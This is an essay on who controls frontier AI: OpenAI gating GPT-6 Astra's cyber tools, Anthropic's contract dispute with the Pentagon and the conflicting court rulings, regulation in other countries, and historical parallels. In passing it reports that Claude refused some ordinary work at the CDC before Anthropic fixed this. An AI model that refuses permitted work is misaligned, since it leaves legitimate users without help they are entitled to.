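Contractors, most of them private companies, did much of the work on American nuclear weapons from the start. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and General Electric took over in 1946. Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, the University of California ran Los Alamos, and a subsidiary of AT&T managed the Sandia weapons laboratory from 1949. Contractors still run most of the American weapons complex. They could leave, as DuPont did, but they could not keep any plutonium and had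 no say in who got the bombs or when a president might use them.

### Who gets Astra's cyber tools

OpenAI decides who gets its most dangerous product. On 1 September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk, the top level in its safety framework. In the 2025 version of that framework, "Critical" meant roughly that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and the company plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

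Anthropic had done something similar in April with its Mythos model, which it offered first for defensive cybersecurity work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's dispute with the Pentagon, describes how Anthropic briefed senior officials before giving anyone outside the company access. Anthropic later gave government partners access. The National Security Agency, the U.S. electronic spying agency, was reportedly among the first to deploy the model.

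The state still decides who may lawfully break into a computer, but OpenAI decides who can use Astra to do it. Hacking without authority has been a federal crime in the United States since the 1980s, and a customer with full access to Astra would break the law by attacking a bank. For some other private hacking tools, a government also controls who gets access. The Israeli company NSO Group needs a licence from Israel's defence ministry for each foreign sale of Pegasus, a program that secretly takes over phones. No American law required OpenAI to get a licence before it released Astra in the United States.

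OpenAI's power to choose will last only as long as Astra stays ahead of the open models.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. According to the California order, Anthropic's terms for this work allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person deciding each time.

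In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining limits but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses for about three months.

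Based on the company's training and testing, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. Anthropic said that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose. It accepted that the department makes military decisions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

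The department argued that Congress and the courts already limit what soldiers may do, so a supplier should not add limits of its own. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that his other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted the forbidden uses. WFMD, a Maryland radio station, quotes him as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement.

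If both sides were telling the truth, neither expected Claude to do either thing soon. They disagreed about who would decide if that changed. Anthropic couldn't have stopped the department anyway, because the limits existed only in a contract and the company could neither see how the department used Claude nor switch it off.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. The first threat treated the company as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February, and the government acted quickly:

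- At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out.
- A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work with no military connection.
- On 3 March he made the designation formal under two separate laws.
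- Within days the department's chief information officer ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Agencies that were not part of the dispute followed. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, told its teams to pause work that used Claude. But on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

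### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March, in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, and ruled on the merits on 27 August. In Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed what it called "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage military supplies during the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the appeals court ruled for the government by two votes to one.

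| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because contract talks had failed |
| Outcome | Lin struck down the measures | The exclusion stands |

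Lin's order rests heavily on what the government could not prove. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government did not answer the company's evidence that it had no way to reach a model after delivery, and then argued that a future version might contain hidden faults. Lin noted that the department and its cloud suppliers test each new version themselves. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and had denied Anthropic a fair hearing, but said the department was free to choose another AI supplier.

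The appeals court accepted a much simpler idea of risk. The 2018 law covers the danger that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the government needs. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas considered manipulation a "certainty" because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law required bad intent too, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

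Katsas was right that a model's refusals remain when a customer uses it, whereas a warhead carries nothing comparable from the company that machined its parts. But there was little evidence that Claude would refuse soldiers. The refusals on record happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The two courts also disagreed about a second incident, in which an Anthropic executive asked another supplier about Claude's part in a military operation that press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to that use, but the appeals court counted Anthropic's questions about operations as a reason for doubt.

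The ruling could affect companies well outside AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), asks whether a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply chain risk. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made the opposite complaint about Lin's decision. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, he argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty soldiers face when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That worry is reasonable, but it is a better reason to change suppliers than to order every military contractor to shun the company, as Hegseth did.

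The case was still open in late November 2026. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

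On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for war activities, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company forbids weapons development, though RedState's coverage of the case lists it among the uses Anthropic allowed.

### What governments can do to developers now

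Besides refusing to buy from a company, a state can fine it or restrict its products. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. The Commission can also demand that a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. In 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the Act, including its rules for high-risk uses, to December 2027 and August 2028.

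In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in the country for about a month, until the company explained more clearly how it used people's data and added age checks. But the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which leaves decisions about force to national governments.

American states rely mostly on disclosure. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, including how they use outside assessors, and to report serious incidents. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is small for these companies. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). These laws let officials and the public learn more about a model, but they don't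 let a state take it over. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended US export controls from chips to models, requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. Biden had also issued an order in 2023 that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs. Trump cancelled that order on his first day back in office.

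Hegseth's second threat against Anthropic relied on the same Act. It is unclear whether the Act's priority for military orders could also force a company to sell on terms it has rejected, or to retrain a model to remove its refusals. No court has decided this, because Hegseth never carried out the threat.

The newest arrangement has no legal force. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Anthropic signed four days after the appeals court upheld its exclusion from Pentagon work, so the government was treating the company as both a security risk and a partner.

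### Could Washington take AI back?

American policy supports the view that the state left AI in private hands by choice. Washington wrote rules on exporting model weights and reporting training runs, then withdrew them. It uses only some of its powers over chips, contracts and emergency production. It could also put pressure on large data centres, which depend on electricity and building permits.

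In 1946, however, Congress had almost nothing to take from private owners. The government had paid for the plants, so the Atomic Energy Act mostly stopped a private industry from starting. AI companies already have shareholders, customers around the world and staff who can resign. Freedom Bunker's report of Michael's interview gives Anthropic's value as almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November. The Constitution requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes, and at that value Anthropic alone would cost more than forty times as much as the Manhattan Project, after inflation.

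Washington could still take control of new models without buying the companies, for example by requiring a licence for each large training run, as it did for reactors after 1954. Congress would have to pass a law, because the Supreme Court's 1952 steel seizure ruling makes it risky for a president to act alone. Licensing would not recover the open models that people have already downloaded.

The Chinese state has considerable control over AI companies without owning them outright. Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. State-backed funds own small stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and at least the ByteDance stake comes with the right to appoint a director. A 2017 law requires organisations to help with intelligence work. ByteDance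 and Alibaba prepared to switch off custom agents when new rules on humanlike AI were due to take effect in July 2026 (South China Morning Post, *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, 2026).

A Chinese company that quarrels with the state also has fewer ways to resist than an American one. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Days later the regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, two days before trading was due to start. Ant has still not listed. Anthropic criticised the American government, won in one court and lost in another, and listed its shares in the same year.

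Even so, Beijing does not have a monopoly on the technology. Private companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot build China's leading models. Beijing could probably stop them from publishing more weights, but so far it has let them continue, perhaps because this spreads Chinese technology abroad.

### Companies as independent powers

Some evidence suggests that AI companies already deal with governments almost as other states do. Anthropic turned down a demand from the defence secretary, and an under secretary exchanged draft clauses with its chief executive before and after his department declared the company hostile. In September, Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council, where governments usually speak to each other. OpenAI and Anthropic decide which agencies and companies see their strongest cyber tools first.

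The English East India Company is a useful comparison because it was an independent power. By the early nineteenth century it had an army larger than Britain's own, collected taxes across much of India and made treaties with Indian rulers. Parliament could still remove its privileges, since the company depended on a charter that came up for renewal every twenty years. Parliament took away most of the company's trading monopoly in 1813 and the rest in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, it transferred the company's territory and army to the Crown.

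AI companies have no army, territory or taxes. To resist the government, Anthropic went to the government's own courts. Its refusal hurt the Pentagon less than it might have because OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours, which fits Dwarkesh Patel's point about competing suppliers. In Mann's terms, Anthropic was using economic power to bargain over the conditions of a sale, as large military suppliers have often done.

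The government tried to seriously damage Anthropic, as Ben Thompson's argument would suggest. The company told the California court that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they took full effect. Lin blocked most of them, Amodei kept his job, and investors bought the shares. Thompson was right that officials would treat limits on military use as a challenge to their authority, but he underestimated the courts.

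The companies' influence inside government may matter more than open refusals. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* describes Project Meridian, which Hegseth set up on 30 September 2026 to recommend future military technology. Its leaders include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. Watchdog groups are suing over its closed meetings, and on 23 November a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records. The project only advises, so it doesn't give private individuals command of force. But suppliers who help a state decide what to buy have less need to bargain with it afterwards.

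None of this has broken the state's monopoly of legitimate force. No AI company claims a right to use violence, and the Pentagon can still fight with whatever tools it has, though it depends on private companies for some of the best ones. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran even after the talks collapsed. Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to stop using them, so for at least that period it relied on a company it called a threat to national security.
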